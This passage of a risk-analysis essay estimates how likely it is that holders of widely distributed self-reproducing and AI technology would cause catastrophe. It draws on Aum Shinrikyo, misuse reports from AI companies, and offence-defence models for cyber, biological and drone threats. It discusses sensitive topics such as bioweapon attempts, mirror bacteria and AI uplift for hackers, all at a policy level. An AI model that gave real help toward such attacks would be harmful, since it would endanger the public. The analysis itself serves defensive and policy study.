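For an attack to happen, a holder must want mass death, be able to cause it, and persist long enough to carry out the plan. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 100,000 has the wish in a given year, one in 100 of those has the ability, and one in ten of those persists. Then *p*, the share of holders who would carry out an attack that year, is one in 100 million. If the technology gave everyone the ability, *p* would rise to one in a million, even if nobody became more violent.

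This makes records of past violence hard to interpret, because they mostly show the three factors multiplied together, and nearly all of them concern people who lacked the ability.

Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, complained that scholars of existential risk had said little about who would use such an ability. Torres later proposed testing whether a person would press a button that instantly killed everybody. FJehn (2026), in *Who shapes global risk?*, explains that this test excludes most terrorists. Rebels who want to free their country, for example, have no reason to kill the people who live there.

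Some people would probably press it. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people want to exterminate humanity, because of severe mental illness, personal trauma or a private belief system. They give no estimate of how many. Groups are rarer because their members have to share a reason, and Kallenborn and Ackerman find three plausible ones:

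- Some believers think a corrupt world must be destroyed so that a better one can replace it.
- Some extreme environmentalists think other species would be better off without humans. The Gaia Liberation Front called humankind a "virus".
- A strict form of negative utilitarianism, the view that morality is about reducing suffering, could imply that ending all life is a kindness. No violent group is known to have adopted it explicitly.

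Even these groups don't all want everyone dead. RISE, a radical environmental group, planned to kill everyone except a few enlightened survivors, who would repopulate the Earth. Analysts can also take apocalyptic talk too literally, since groups such as Islamic State have used it to recruit members and keep them through hard times.

The need for helpers has been an important protection against attacks. An attacker who needs a dozen helpers has to find a dozen people who want the same thing, and any of them might go to the police. Self-reproducing technology needs little human labour, so it could remove much of this protection.

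### Aum Shinrikyo

The best-studied group that sought mass death is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws on accounts from key insiders. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, summarises its findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

Aum began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and about two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

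Aum Shinrikyo's aims changed gradually. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, at first taught that he and his followers would avert an apocalypse, later that only they would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. Aum seems to have turned to mass violence after the 1990 parliamentary election, in which it spent millions and won almost no votes. By then its members had killed a follower who wanted to leave, and a lawyer who opposed the sect, along with his wife and baby son. Each crime made the next one easier, and those involved found it harder to leave.

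Aum's biological attacks all failed. In 1990 its members drove trucks around Tokyo spraying what they believed was a deadly toxin near the parliament, the Imperial Palace, an airport and two American naval bases. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, and the authorities didn't notice. One member fell into a tank used to produce the toxin and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. In 1993 Aum sprayed what was meant to be anthrax from the roof of one of its buildings. Neighbours complained about the smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until 1995. Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that Aum never obtained a dangerous strain of anthrax or of the bacterium that makes the toxin. Even if it had, several other obstacles would probably have made the attacks fail.

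Asahara concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were meant to trick groups like his into wasting their time. But Aum kept trying other weapons, and on 20 March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. The attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 1999).

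So Aum wanted to kill many people and was very persistent, but it had very little ability. It is less clear whether it wanted human extinction. Kallenborn and Ackerman include it among groups that wanted to destroy civilisation. FJehn cites interviews with members, from which the sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer concluded that they hoped to survive a nuclear war started by others and then hold power in Japan. That hope is somewhat reassuring if the weapon is a bomb, but a group that released an engineered plague and expected to survive it could kill far more people than it intended.

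Aum also shows that the number of holders can be misleading when many of them obey one person. About a dozen people in the inner circle personally committed the crimes, while ordinary members helped, often unknowingly. If each of the 10,000 members had owned a self-reproducing factory, the formula would have treated them as independent holders, even though most would have done what Asahara told them.

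*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after the Tokyo attack, senior American politicians and scholars predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Some 25 years later, nothing on the scale they feared had happened. War on the Rocks, a security website, describes a long history of terrorists who were fascinated by biological weapons but failed to make them work, and argues that only help from a state could change this.

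AI may provide some of that help. The UK AI Security Institute has found that AI makes novices much better at planning difficult laboratory work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that it is hard to tell how much the difficulty of getting materials still holds attackers back.

### Rough figures for *p*

One starting point is the rate of mass shootings, since many mass shooters had the means to kill and used them. In the United States, public shootings that kill at least four people rarely number more than about ten a year. Among roughly 260 million adults, that is about one attacker per 26 million each year. At this rate, a billion holders would make about 38 attempts a year, and defence would have to stop about 99.97% of them to keep the yearly risk of a successful attack to 1%.

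This rate could be too high, because most shooters want to kill particular people or a crowd, and few want to kill everyone, though Eric Harris, one of the two Columbine killers, wrote that he wanted to kill mankind. It could also be too low, because a person who would never shoot strangers might be willing to start a machine that killed them far away.

Trained biologists more closely resemble the people who would hold an engineered organism. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports the view of Swiss researchers that there had been only one large misuse of biological research, the anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001. If 180,000 people had the necessary skill throughout the years 2001 to 2018, one attack implies a yearly rate of about one in three million. With only one event, the true rate could easily be anywhere from one in 600,000 to one in 130 million.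 Starting the count in the year of the attack also pushes the estimate up. The letters killed five people with a disease that doesn't normally spread from person to person, so they are weak evidence of how many biologists would want to kill billions.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* instead extrapolates from the size of past attacks. Among attacks with chemical and biological weapons, one that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. If this pattern held for much larger attacks, about one attack in 70,000 would kill more than five billion people. The paper calls this method naive, and it is a poor guide to a new technology. Past attackers had weapons that could not copy themselves, so their failure to kill billions doesn't show that they would have refrained if they had been able to.

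A holder's ability to carry out an attack depends partly on how many difficult steps it takes. Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* models a biological attack as a chain of steps, each of which a powerful actor is more likely to complete than a weak one. If there are many steps, the culprit is probably powerful, even though weak actors are far more numerous, but weak actors quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls.

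A simplified example shows how sharp the change can be. Suppose 100 amateurs and one government each make one attempt at an attack, and that an amateur completes each step half the time and the government nine times in ten. If the attack takes ten steps, the government is three to four times as likely to succeed as the whole group of amateurs is to produce at least one success. If it takes two steps, the expected number of successes is 25 for the amateurs and about 0.8 for the government. Technology that builds and copies itself removes steps, so *p* could rise suddenly after decades in which terrorists failed.

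### What AI companies see

AI is the first technology of this kind that very large numbers of people can use, and the companies that sell it publish reports on misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes cyber operations by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals seeking money and politically motivated individuals. According to CyberScoop (2026), the cases include a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced hacking tools. The report also covers biological misuse, conventional weapons, scams, surveillance and influence campaigns.

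OpenAI's cases from February 2026 mostly involve money and politics. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes romance scams, other frauds and several covert influence campaigns. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), the people behind them typically combined AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts.

The clearest change is in ability. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that technical skill no longer separates the most dangerous users from the rest, and that how well they organise the AI's work matters more. ITPro's *Anthropic warns AI is helping lower the bar for up-and-coming hackers* reports that the least skilled users employed about 16 attack techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The formula's assumption that holders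 are equally able was one of its less realistic ones, but AI may be making it more accurate.

These reports can't provide a value for *p*, because a company counts only the misuse it detects on its own service and cannot see what people do with open weights on their own computers. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* notes that the 832 accounts were only some of those Anthropic banned, chosen because Anthropic had enough detail about them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that criminal uses of AI-generated content are well documented, but systematic data on how common and how serious they are is limited.

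Most of the published cases involve people who want money, secrets or influence, and who need a functioning society to enjoy them. This is weak evidence that few attackers want mass death. There is less reason to expect attacks to stop when they fail at first, because an AI agent can keep trying after its user would have lost patience.

### Harm by people who mean well

A holder can also cause a disaster while trying to help. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this becomes more likely as more people can act alone.

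One example is the gene drive, a technique that makes nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit an altered gene. It might stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria, but it might also damage wild populations. Suppose that releasing a certain gene drive would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1 on some scale. Each holder estimates this value with a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and releases the gene drive only if the estimate is above zero. A single holder would mistakenly release it about 16% of the time.

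| Well-meaning holders | Chance that at least one releases the mosquitoes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Most holders in this example correctly decide to wait, but the most optimistic one decides for everybody, even though no holder is selfish or biased in favour of acting.

Something similar happened with wild rabbits, which also reproduce themselves. Many people could have introduced them to Australia. In 1859 a landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two for hunting and reportedly said that they "could do little harm". The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

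Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Holders can share what they know before anyone acts, or vote and accept the result. If they can't communicate, each can demand stronger evidence before acting. In a version of the model where good and bad projects are equally common, four holders do best if each acts only when the estimated value is above 1. American microbiologists cooperated in this way in 1974, when they stopped certain genetic experiments until a conference could agree on safety guidelines.

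Those microbiologists were members of one profession, but a billion holders could not settle each question at a conference. They would need laws or some other shared rule, which would bring back part of the public authority that individual control was meant to replace. If they all consulted the same AI model instead, they would behave more like one holder, with a 16% chance of error in the example, but they might all release their mosquitoes at once if the model was wrong.

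Divided control has the reverse problem if every body has a veto, because the most pessimistic one then decides.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that unilateral action usually does more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought it wrong. They accept that mavericks may have benefited humanity overall, perhaps because other pressures made most people too obedient. This is a good reason not to demand conformity everywhere, but it is weaker for things that copy themselves. Society can usually abandon a bad idea, but it may be unable to remove something that copies itself after releasing it, as happened with rabbits in Australia.

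### States and institutions

States have killed far more people than lone individuals have. Dutton et al. (2005) write that the twentieth century saw more systematic slaughters than any other, and Caplan attributes more than 100 million civilian deaths in that century to totalitarian governments alone. One of the best-funded private groups ever to seek mass death killed thirteen people in the Tokyo attack.

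FJehn concludes that researchers worry too much about lone fanatics. The United States and Russia hold almost 90% of nuclear weapons, and only a few companies can build the most powerful AI models. These governments and companies probably don't want to ruin the world, but competition and the pursuit of profit lead them to accept risks on everyone's behalf. Sotos would include any resulting accidents in *p*, since his definition covers folly and poor design as well as hatred.

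The record of nuclear weapons suggests that this part of *p* is not negligible. Foresight Institute describes two close calls. In 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, Vasili Arkhipov refused to let his submarine's captain launch a nuclear weapon at American ships. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov ignored a Soviet warning system that had falsely detected five incoming missiles. In both cases institutions had put the world in danger, but they also included someone who could say no, whereas a person acting alone has no colleague to object.

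The comparison of death tolls shows that we cannot presume governments are safe, and that ordinary officials will take part in mass murder if an organisation tells them to. It doesn't show that individuals would be safer holders, because governments had armies, prisons and control of the food supply, while individuals had knives, guns and homemade bombs. No individuals have ever had the same means as governments, so a fair comparison isn't possible.

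The tolls also come from massacres, whereas the formula concerns the end of civilisation. Most murderous governments wanted to rule or remake the survivors, and their leaders wanted to live. Governments also have territory that others can threaten in return. Some of the individuals whom Kallenborn and Ackerman describe want no survivors and do not care about retaliation. Individuals might therefore have a higher *p* than governments for ending civilisation, even though governments are much more likely to commit massacres.

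Having fewer holders is safer only if each one isn't correspondingly more dangerous. One holder with a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe poses the same risk as 10,000 holders with a one-in-a-million chance each. Over a century, that one holder would have a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe, the same as a million of the others would have together in a single year. If that holder were a ruler nobody could resist, *d* would be zero.

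## Whether defence can keep pace with attack

With a billion holders, defences might have to stop 99.999% of attacks to keep the risk of catastrophe low. No single barrier is likely to be that good, but several together might be. If an attack has to get past five barriers and each independently stops 90% of what reaches it, one attack in 100,000 succeeds. Whether people can build such defences, and keep improving them as attackers improve, depends on the offence-defence balance, which is the cost of attacking compared with the cost of defending against the attack.

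### Measuring the balance

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the idea its modern form in 1978, when he tried to explain why countries that only want to be safe still arm against one another. He asked whether a country must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces, and whether it is better to strike first than to wait. If defence has the advantage, a country can protect itself without alarming its neighbours much, but if attack does, even a peaceful country may feel it has to strike first.

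Most later writers focused on cost. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) compared the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with that of the forces defending it. If it takes $3 million of attacking forces to beat $1 million of defending ones, the balance is 3:1. Glaser and Kaufmann thought critics had exaggerated how hard this is to measure.

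The balance between attack and defence is harder to measure away from the battlefield. A successful cyberattack might steal one file or cut off electricity for a week. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several meanings of the balance, including which side has to spend more, how much damage attacks do and how easily one side can coerce the other. The paper concludes that asking which side is ahead is probably not very useful, and that it is better to work on helping defence. That is good advice for an engineer, but anyone deciding whether to give a technology to a billion people needs some estimate of who would win. Self-reproducing technology makes this harder to estimate, because an attacker may pay only for the first copy.

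A shift towards defence may not always help, either. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attack has a moderate one. In the worst case, they need large arsenals to deter each other and fight large wars when deterrence fails. A bigger advantage for attack makes war likely but shorter and cheaper, which is little comfort if the weapon could kill everyone.

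### More effort on both sides

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. They give the example of a wall along a border. Half a wall is nearly useless because the attacker goes round it, as Germany went round France's Maginot Line in 1940. Doubling the spending completes the wall and makes it far more than twice as useful.

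Their model of software is similar. Suppose a program has ten unknown faults, and attackers and defenders each search for them at random. Defenders repair every fault they find, so attackers need one that the defenders have missed. If attackers find *A* faults and defenders find *D*, then on average *A* × (10 − *D*)/10 of the faults the attackers found will remain unrepaired. The table shows this average when both sides find the same number of faults.

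| Faults each side finds | Unrepaired faults attackers can expect to hold | Chance that they hold at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

At first, extra effort on both sides helps attackers, because the two sides mostly find different faults. After the halfway point it helps defenders, who leave less and less for attackers to find. The middle column shows this pattern, which is Garfinkel and Dafoe's main result. Against an attacker who needs only one way in, defence achieves very little until it is almost complete. The last column shows that such an attacker still has a 90% chance of finding a way in after defenders have repaired nine faults out of ten.

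The model leaves out the new faults that programmers keep adding. It also treats the two sides' discoveries as unrelated. Attackers and defenders with similar AI tools might find the same faults, which would help defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that automated searching might help attackers in the short run, but would clearly favour defenders if defenders could find most faults faster than programmers created them.

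Giving the technology to more people means that more people look for faults, both to exploit them and to repair them. A thousand independent attackers would together find almost every fault the defenders had missed. But the defenders could also search more thoroughly with the help of a thousand volunteers, and once one volunteer reports a fault, everyone can have the repair.

### Why defence may have to win everywhere

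Pessimists doubt that a successful defence in one field would be enough. Someone who wants to kill millions can choose between pathogens, drones, cyberattacks and weapons nobody has thought of yet, while defenders have to prepare for all of them. If there were ten ways to cause a catastrophe and defence had an independent 95% chance of being good enough against each, it would have only about a 60% chance of being good enough against all ten.

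Attackers also look for weak points, so the average strength of the defences can be misleading. If defences stop 99.999% of attacks in nine fields but only half in the tenth, a well-informed attacker will choose the tenth. The many-holders formula should then use the success rate of the weakest defence.

Attackers might also overwhelm a defence that normally works. A health service that could contain one epidemic might collapse under two at once. Better technology doesn't necessarily solve this. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very capable AI model of proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a less capable model.

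If the pessimists are right, giving everyone a complete copy of a general-purpose technology is safe only if defence wins in every field where someone could use it to cause a catastrophe. This counts most heavily against individual control, because the other arrangements have alternatives where defence fails. Under restricted making, a provider could remove the abilities that defenders can't cope with and leave the rest. A few governments that check one another could threaten retaliation.

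### Immune systems

Optimists reply that defenders get the technology too, and that they far outnumber attackers, have more money and computing power, and don't need to hide. Defenders can also slow an attack down. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) gives the examples of requiring a person to approve risky actions, limiting the speed of transfers and locking accounts. Attackers often work slowly to avoid setting off alarms. In the paper's model, a small improvement in how quickly defenders detect intruders, relative to how quickly intruders get through, can offset an exponential increase in the number of attacks.

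The optimists' best argument is that defenders can end an outbreak of a self-copying threat without stopping every infection. Suppose each person with a disease infects three others. If air filters halve the spread and masks halve what remains, each person infects 0.75 others on average, and the outbreak dies out. An outbreak that began with 1,000 people would reach about 4,000 in total. Each measure is only 50% effective, far below 99.999%. The same calculation applies to a computer worm if people clean or repair their machines fast enough.

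Defences can spread too. A company can offer a software fix to every user at once, and vaccinated people help protect their neighbours. Optimists expect the world to develop something like immune systems in this way. Active shields would be the most ambitious of these.

But if each person infected ten others, the same two measures would only reduce that to 2.5, and the outbreak would keep growing. An attacker may be able to choose a faster-spreading threat or start it in many places. Immune systems also don't help against weapons that kill without spreading. We therefore have to work out field by field whether the optimists are right.

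### Software

Software provides the most evidence, because attackers and defenders were both using AI on a large scale by late 2026. Defenders seemed to move first. Software makers released fixes at record rates over the summer, and in late September *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) later quoted the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. The kernel is the core of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet.

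On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Their AI agents worked faster than people, searched exhaustively and cost little to run. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the NCSC said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agents were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later ones might be stealthier.

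The change appears to have been sudden in Japan. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article by Nippon.com staff, reports that companies told the privacy regulator about fewer than 200 breaches a month from April to June, but 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for all of September, so the daily rate rose about fivefold from September to October. The breaches since April exposed some 260 million personal records, roughly twice Japan's population, because many people were victims more than once.

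These numbers don't measure how many of the attacks involved AI, though experts think many did. The regulator counted reports, and one attack on a cloud provider can lead several companies to file separate reports. But the figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so the true total may be higher. Companies also report a breach when they discover it, which may be well after it happened.

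The rise looks like the first half of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, where attackers gain first. But in their model attackers win by finding faults that nobody else knows about, whereas most of the attacks the NCSC saw succeeded because organisations had neglected ordinary precautions. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that a balance favouring defence helps only those who invest in defence. Many hospitals, schools and small firms can't do so quickly. A patch may even put them in more danger for a while, because attackers can study it to find the fault it fixes. According to The Record, the NCSC has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers old faults.

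Defenders also can't use AI as freely as attackers can. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, cited the security researcher Halvar Flake's view that attackers face technical problems and defenders face political ones. An attacking program can detect whether it has got in, and it loses little if it fails. A defensive program often gets no clear sign of success, and a mistake can shut down the business it was protecting. Somebody therefore has to check its actions and answer for them, which slows it down. Britain is building an automated defence called Cyber Shield, but Martin reports that Chismon thinks nobody can rely on such systems yet.

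Meanwhile, attackers' tools are improving. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported on 1 December that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test the UK AI Security Institute had built, even though the test's designers had not planted a flaw for them to find. The NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install security patches within hours.

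The most promising long-term defence is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has some property. A proof can cover every input within stated limits, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. Verification has always been extremely slow, and proving the core of one secure operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, the shared components from which programmers build other software. Claude wrote the proofs in a project with the company Theorem, and found bugs that had escaped notice for years. For one kind of fault, such a proof moves defenders directly to the bottom row of the table, because it leaves attackers no faults of that kind to find.

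The proofs have limits. One proof shows that certain test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) explain in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof covers only the model of the program and the specification that somebody wrote for it. If the specification leaves out something important, a program can satisfy it and still be unsafe. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells help with this problem, but the point is correct. Proofs also wouldn't have prevented many of the break-ins of 2026, because they don't protect a company that leaves a working password where attackers can find it.

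Defenders could eventually win in software, since a program has a finite number of faults and everyone can copy a repair. They were not winning at the end of 2026, and getting organisations to use existing defences was a larger part of the problem than inventing new ones.

### Biology

People can't repair their bodies as quickly as their computers. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) discusses the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that publishing software code helps defenders more than attackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret and programmers fix them once they are known. An army has much less to gain from publishing a map of its land mines. A newly discovered weakness in the human immune system is more like the minefield, because everyone can learn about it but nobody can fix it quickly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that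 attack already has the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. The report adds that AI built for defence may also speed up attack.

The earliest defence is screening, in which companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This works only if every supplier does it, since an attacker can look for one that doesn't. The lists also need constant updating. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that AI-designed variants of harmful proteins had got past screening programs. The team worked with suppliers on an update that caught most of them, but not all.

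If a pathogen gets out anyway, clean indoor air can slow its spread. Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light work even when nobody knows which pathogen is in the room, so the same equipment can protect against two epidemics at once. That partly answers the pessimists' worry that attackers could overwhelm a health service. It is uncertain how much clean air would reduce a severe epidemic, and the success that Buterin's *d/acc* describes is in an imagined outbreak in 2042. The filters must also be installed before the pathogen arrives.

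Slowing the spread of a disease can allow a vaccine to arrive in time. Scientists published the genome of the Covid virus in January 2020, and Britain began vaccinating the public that December. If cases of a new disease doubled every four days and nothing slowed it, one case would become eight billion in little more than four months. If each doubling took twelve days, it would take about 13 months. Real epidemics slow down as fewer people are left to infect, but the comparison shows why slowing the spread and making vaccines quickly work better together. Buterin hopes that medical centres everywhere will be able to make a new vaccine within weeks from published instructions, and that testing sewage will reveal outbreaks very early. Factories that build factories could help make the vaccines, and AI could help design them.

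Mirror life would defeat many of these defences. The molecules in living things have a handedness, like gloves, and all known life shares the same handedness in its proteins and the same handedness in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite handedness in both. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium could infect people, animals and plants, that immune systems might largely fail to recognise it, and that its natural predators might not be able to control it. Some of the scientists had once hoped to make mirror organisms. The group thought it would take at least a decade to make one, and advised that nobody should try without strong evidence that it would be safe.

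Air filters would stop a mirror bacterium, because they catch particles regardless of their handedness, but they can't protect a forest or a wheat field. The scientists therefore recommended not building it, which is Joy's relinquishment applied to one narrow technology. Their warning supports the pessimists' claim that defence may lose in some fields. Society need not restrict all of biology, however, as long as it can keep the prohibition narrow and enforce it.

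### Drones and replicating machines

With missiles, the attacker keeps gaining as both sides spend more. Suppose each interceptor has a 90% chance of destroying its target. On average, one missile gets through when ten meet ten interceptors, and ten get through when a hundred meet a hundred. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that defenders could ever launch enough interceptors to stop every missile, because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

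A defender could still keep the number of hits down by spending more than the attacker. To limit the expected number of hits to one, it would need 10 interceptors against 10 missiles, 200 against 100, and 3,000 against 1,000. The number of interceptors needed per missile therefore rises only from one to three as the attack grows a hundredfold. An actor with self-reproducing factories might be able to build that many, if its factories were at least as productive as the attacker's.

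Defending against drones might be easier. Defensive drones can hover around a target, coordinate their movements and deal with several attackers in turn, so a large enough swarm might close every gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought it "plausible but far from certain" that defence would eventually benefit from larger swarms, and expected attackers to gain first. In the war in Ukraine both armies have used huge numbers of cheap drones, and Ukraine has used cheap interceptor drones against Russian ones. This shows that drones can fight drones, but not that anyone could protect every street in a country against a private swarm. A city has far more places to attack than a warship, which is a single target with a navy around it.

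Nobody has built a machine that copies itself in the open, so there is no experience of defending against one. Simple arithmetic suggests that the speed of copying would matter most. Suppose defenders keep a million machines ready and an attacker secretly starts with one. The attacker needs about 20 doublings to match them. If the attacker's machines double every month, defenders have 20 months to notice, and industry on that scale is hard to hide. If they double every fifteen minutes, as Gubrud imagined for molecular machines, defenders have five hours. Defence against slow replicators therefore looks feasible if somebody is watching, but defence against fast ones would have to be automatic and already in place everywhere.

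### Surveillance and the power it gives

Some defences protect the target without requiring anyone to watch people. A program proved correct resists attack whoever the attacker is, and an air filter cleans the air without identifying the person who coughed. Other defences try to stop an attack at its source, which means finding out who is ordering DNA, running large computations or building machines at home. The harder targets are to defend, the more people have to rely on watching possible attackers. This concentrates power even if everyone has a copy of the technology, because somebody has to run the surveillance and act on what it finds.

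Buterin wants to reduce this problem with cryptography. In *d/acc* he imagines thousands of people sharing readings from their air testers so that others can avoid infected places. A zero-knowledge proof would let a device prove a statement about its data without revealing the data. Differential privacy would add small random errors to the published results, so that nobody could work out one person's contribution. Both methods suit questions about places and populations, but they help much less with catching an attacker, because that requires identifying a person.

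Even a very accurate system would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose it watches a billion holders, of whom 1,000 plan an attack in a given year. It flags all 1,000, but also one in 10,000 of the others. The police would then investigate about 101,000 people, some 99% of them innocent. The false alarm rate would have to fall to one in a million for half the suspects to be guilty. Encryption would protect the privacy of everyone the system didn't flag, but it wouldn't protect the 100,000 innocent people it did flag or limit what the police could do to them.

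Surveillance of the public may also miss the most dangerous actors. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and points out that governments normally exempt their own militaries from safety rules.

DNA screening shows how far privacy-preserving monitoring can go. SecureDNA, a nonprofit service, checks encrypted orders against a list of hazards without seeing what the customer is ordering. This works well because the service has a narrow physical step to guard and a fairly clear idea of what is dangerous. But it has to hide parts of the list that attackers could use as a guide, so the public can't check that those parts contain only hazards. That matters little when the list can only match DNA, but if a similar system searched messages or computations, a government could add its critics' names to the list without outsiders noticing. Independent auditors from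 rival countries could inspect such a list and refuse to approve changes, but this safeguard would work only if the government couldn't switch the system on without them.

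## Whether an early lead becomes permanent

Auditors from a rival country can block an abuse of surveillance only while their country is strong enough for its refusal to matter. Every arrangement in which several powers restrain one another has this weakness. One holder of the technology will probably be ahead when the transition begins, and whether the others can keep up depends on how a holder's growth rate changes with its size.

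### Proportional growth and returns to scale

If two holders grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio between them stays fixed. The owner of doubling machinery kept eight times as much of it as the rival who started three months late, even as both totals grew.

The ratio changes if size itself is an advantage. A large holder may buy parts more cheaply, learn from more customers or get more out of each researcher. Suppose a holder with resources *x* has *cx*^(1+*a*) one step later, where *c* is the same for everyone and *a* measures how much size helps. Dividing the leader's resources by the rival's cancels *c*, so each step raises their ratio to the power 1 + *a*. If the ratio begins at *R*₀, then after *t* steps it is:

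*R*ₜ = *R*₀^((1+*a*)^*t*)

Buterin's essay on the balance of power gives the example of a holder whose resources grow from 2 times a rival's to 2.02 times in one step. Setting 2^(1+*a*) equal to 2.02 makes *a* about 0.0144. The table compares this with growth in which size makes no difference and growth in which size is an equally slight disadvantage.

| Steps | Size is a slight handicap (*a* = −0.0144) | Size makes no difference (*a* = 0) | Size is a slight advantage (*a* = 0.0144) |
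|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 50 | 1.4 | 2 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 2 | 18 |
| 200 | 1.04 | 2 | about 160,000 |

At a ratio of 18, the leader has about 95% of what the two own together. Reaching that ratio takes a century if each step is a year, but only about eight years if each step is a month. Faster technology could therefore turn a minor advantage into dominance within a few years, and a change in the ratio from 2 to 2.02 would be hard to notice at the time. Small leads are less dangerous, since a holder who starts 10% ahead is only about 50% ahead after 100 steps.

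### What holds a leader back

Large countries and companies have had advantages of scale for centuries, and none of them has ended up owning everything. One reason is that large organizations are harder to coordinate. A team of ten contains 45 pairs of people who may need to talk to each other, while a team of a thousand contains almost 500,000. Departments also compete with each other, and bad news often fails to reach the people in charge.

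Automation would probably reduce these costs of size without eliminating them. Copies of an AI model start with the same knowledge, so nobody has to recruit or train each one. But they also share blind spots, and something still has to check their work.

Leads also shrink because ideas leak and imitation is easier than discovery. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, an Oxford institute that studies the effects of AI, cites Japan and China, which grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology. Sometimes imitators need only a hint. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a chart showing that the model did better with more computing time, and that alone made similar systems much easier to build.

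Closed products may slow this leakage, which is why Buterin wanted laws that spread technology. Automated research could slow it further. In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter expects leaks and spying to fall sharply once AI does the research, because no human will know the important secrets and a human spy cannot join a staff of AI systems. Physical products are harder to protect, since a buyer can take a robot or a chip apart.

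Trade and sabotage also work against a leader. Trade lets smaller holders combine into a larger economic unit, and rivals can sabotage a project they fear, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to.

### How far open models trailed in late 2026

Open-weight models show how quickly AI abilities spread beyond the companies that first develop them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each major open model with the first public closed model to match its score. On 3 December, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

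The gap grows between releases. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and it fell a day further behind each day after that.

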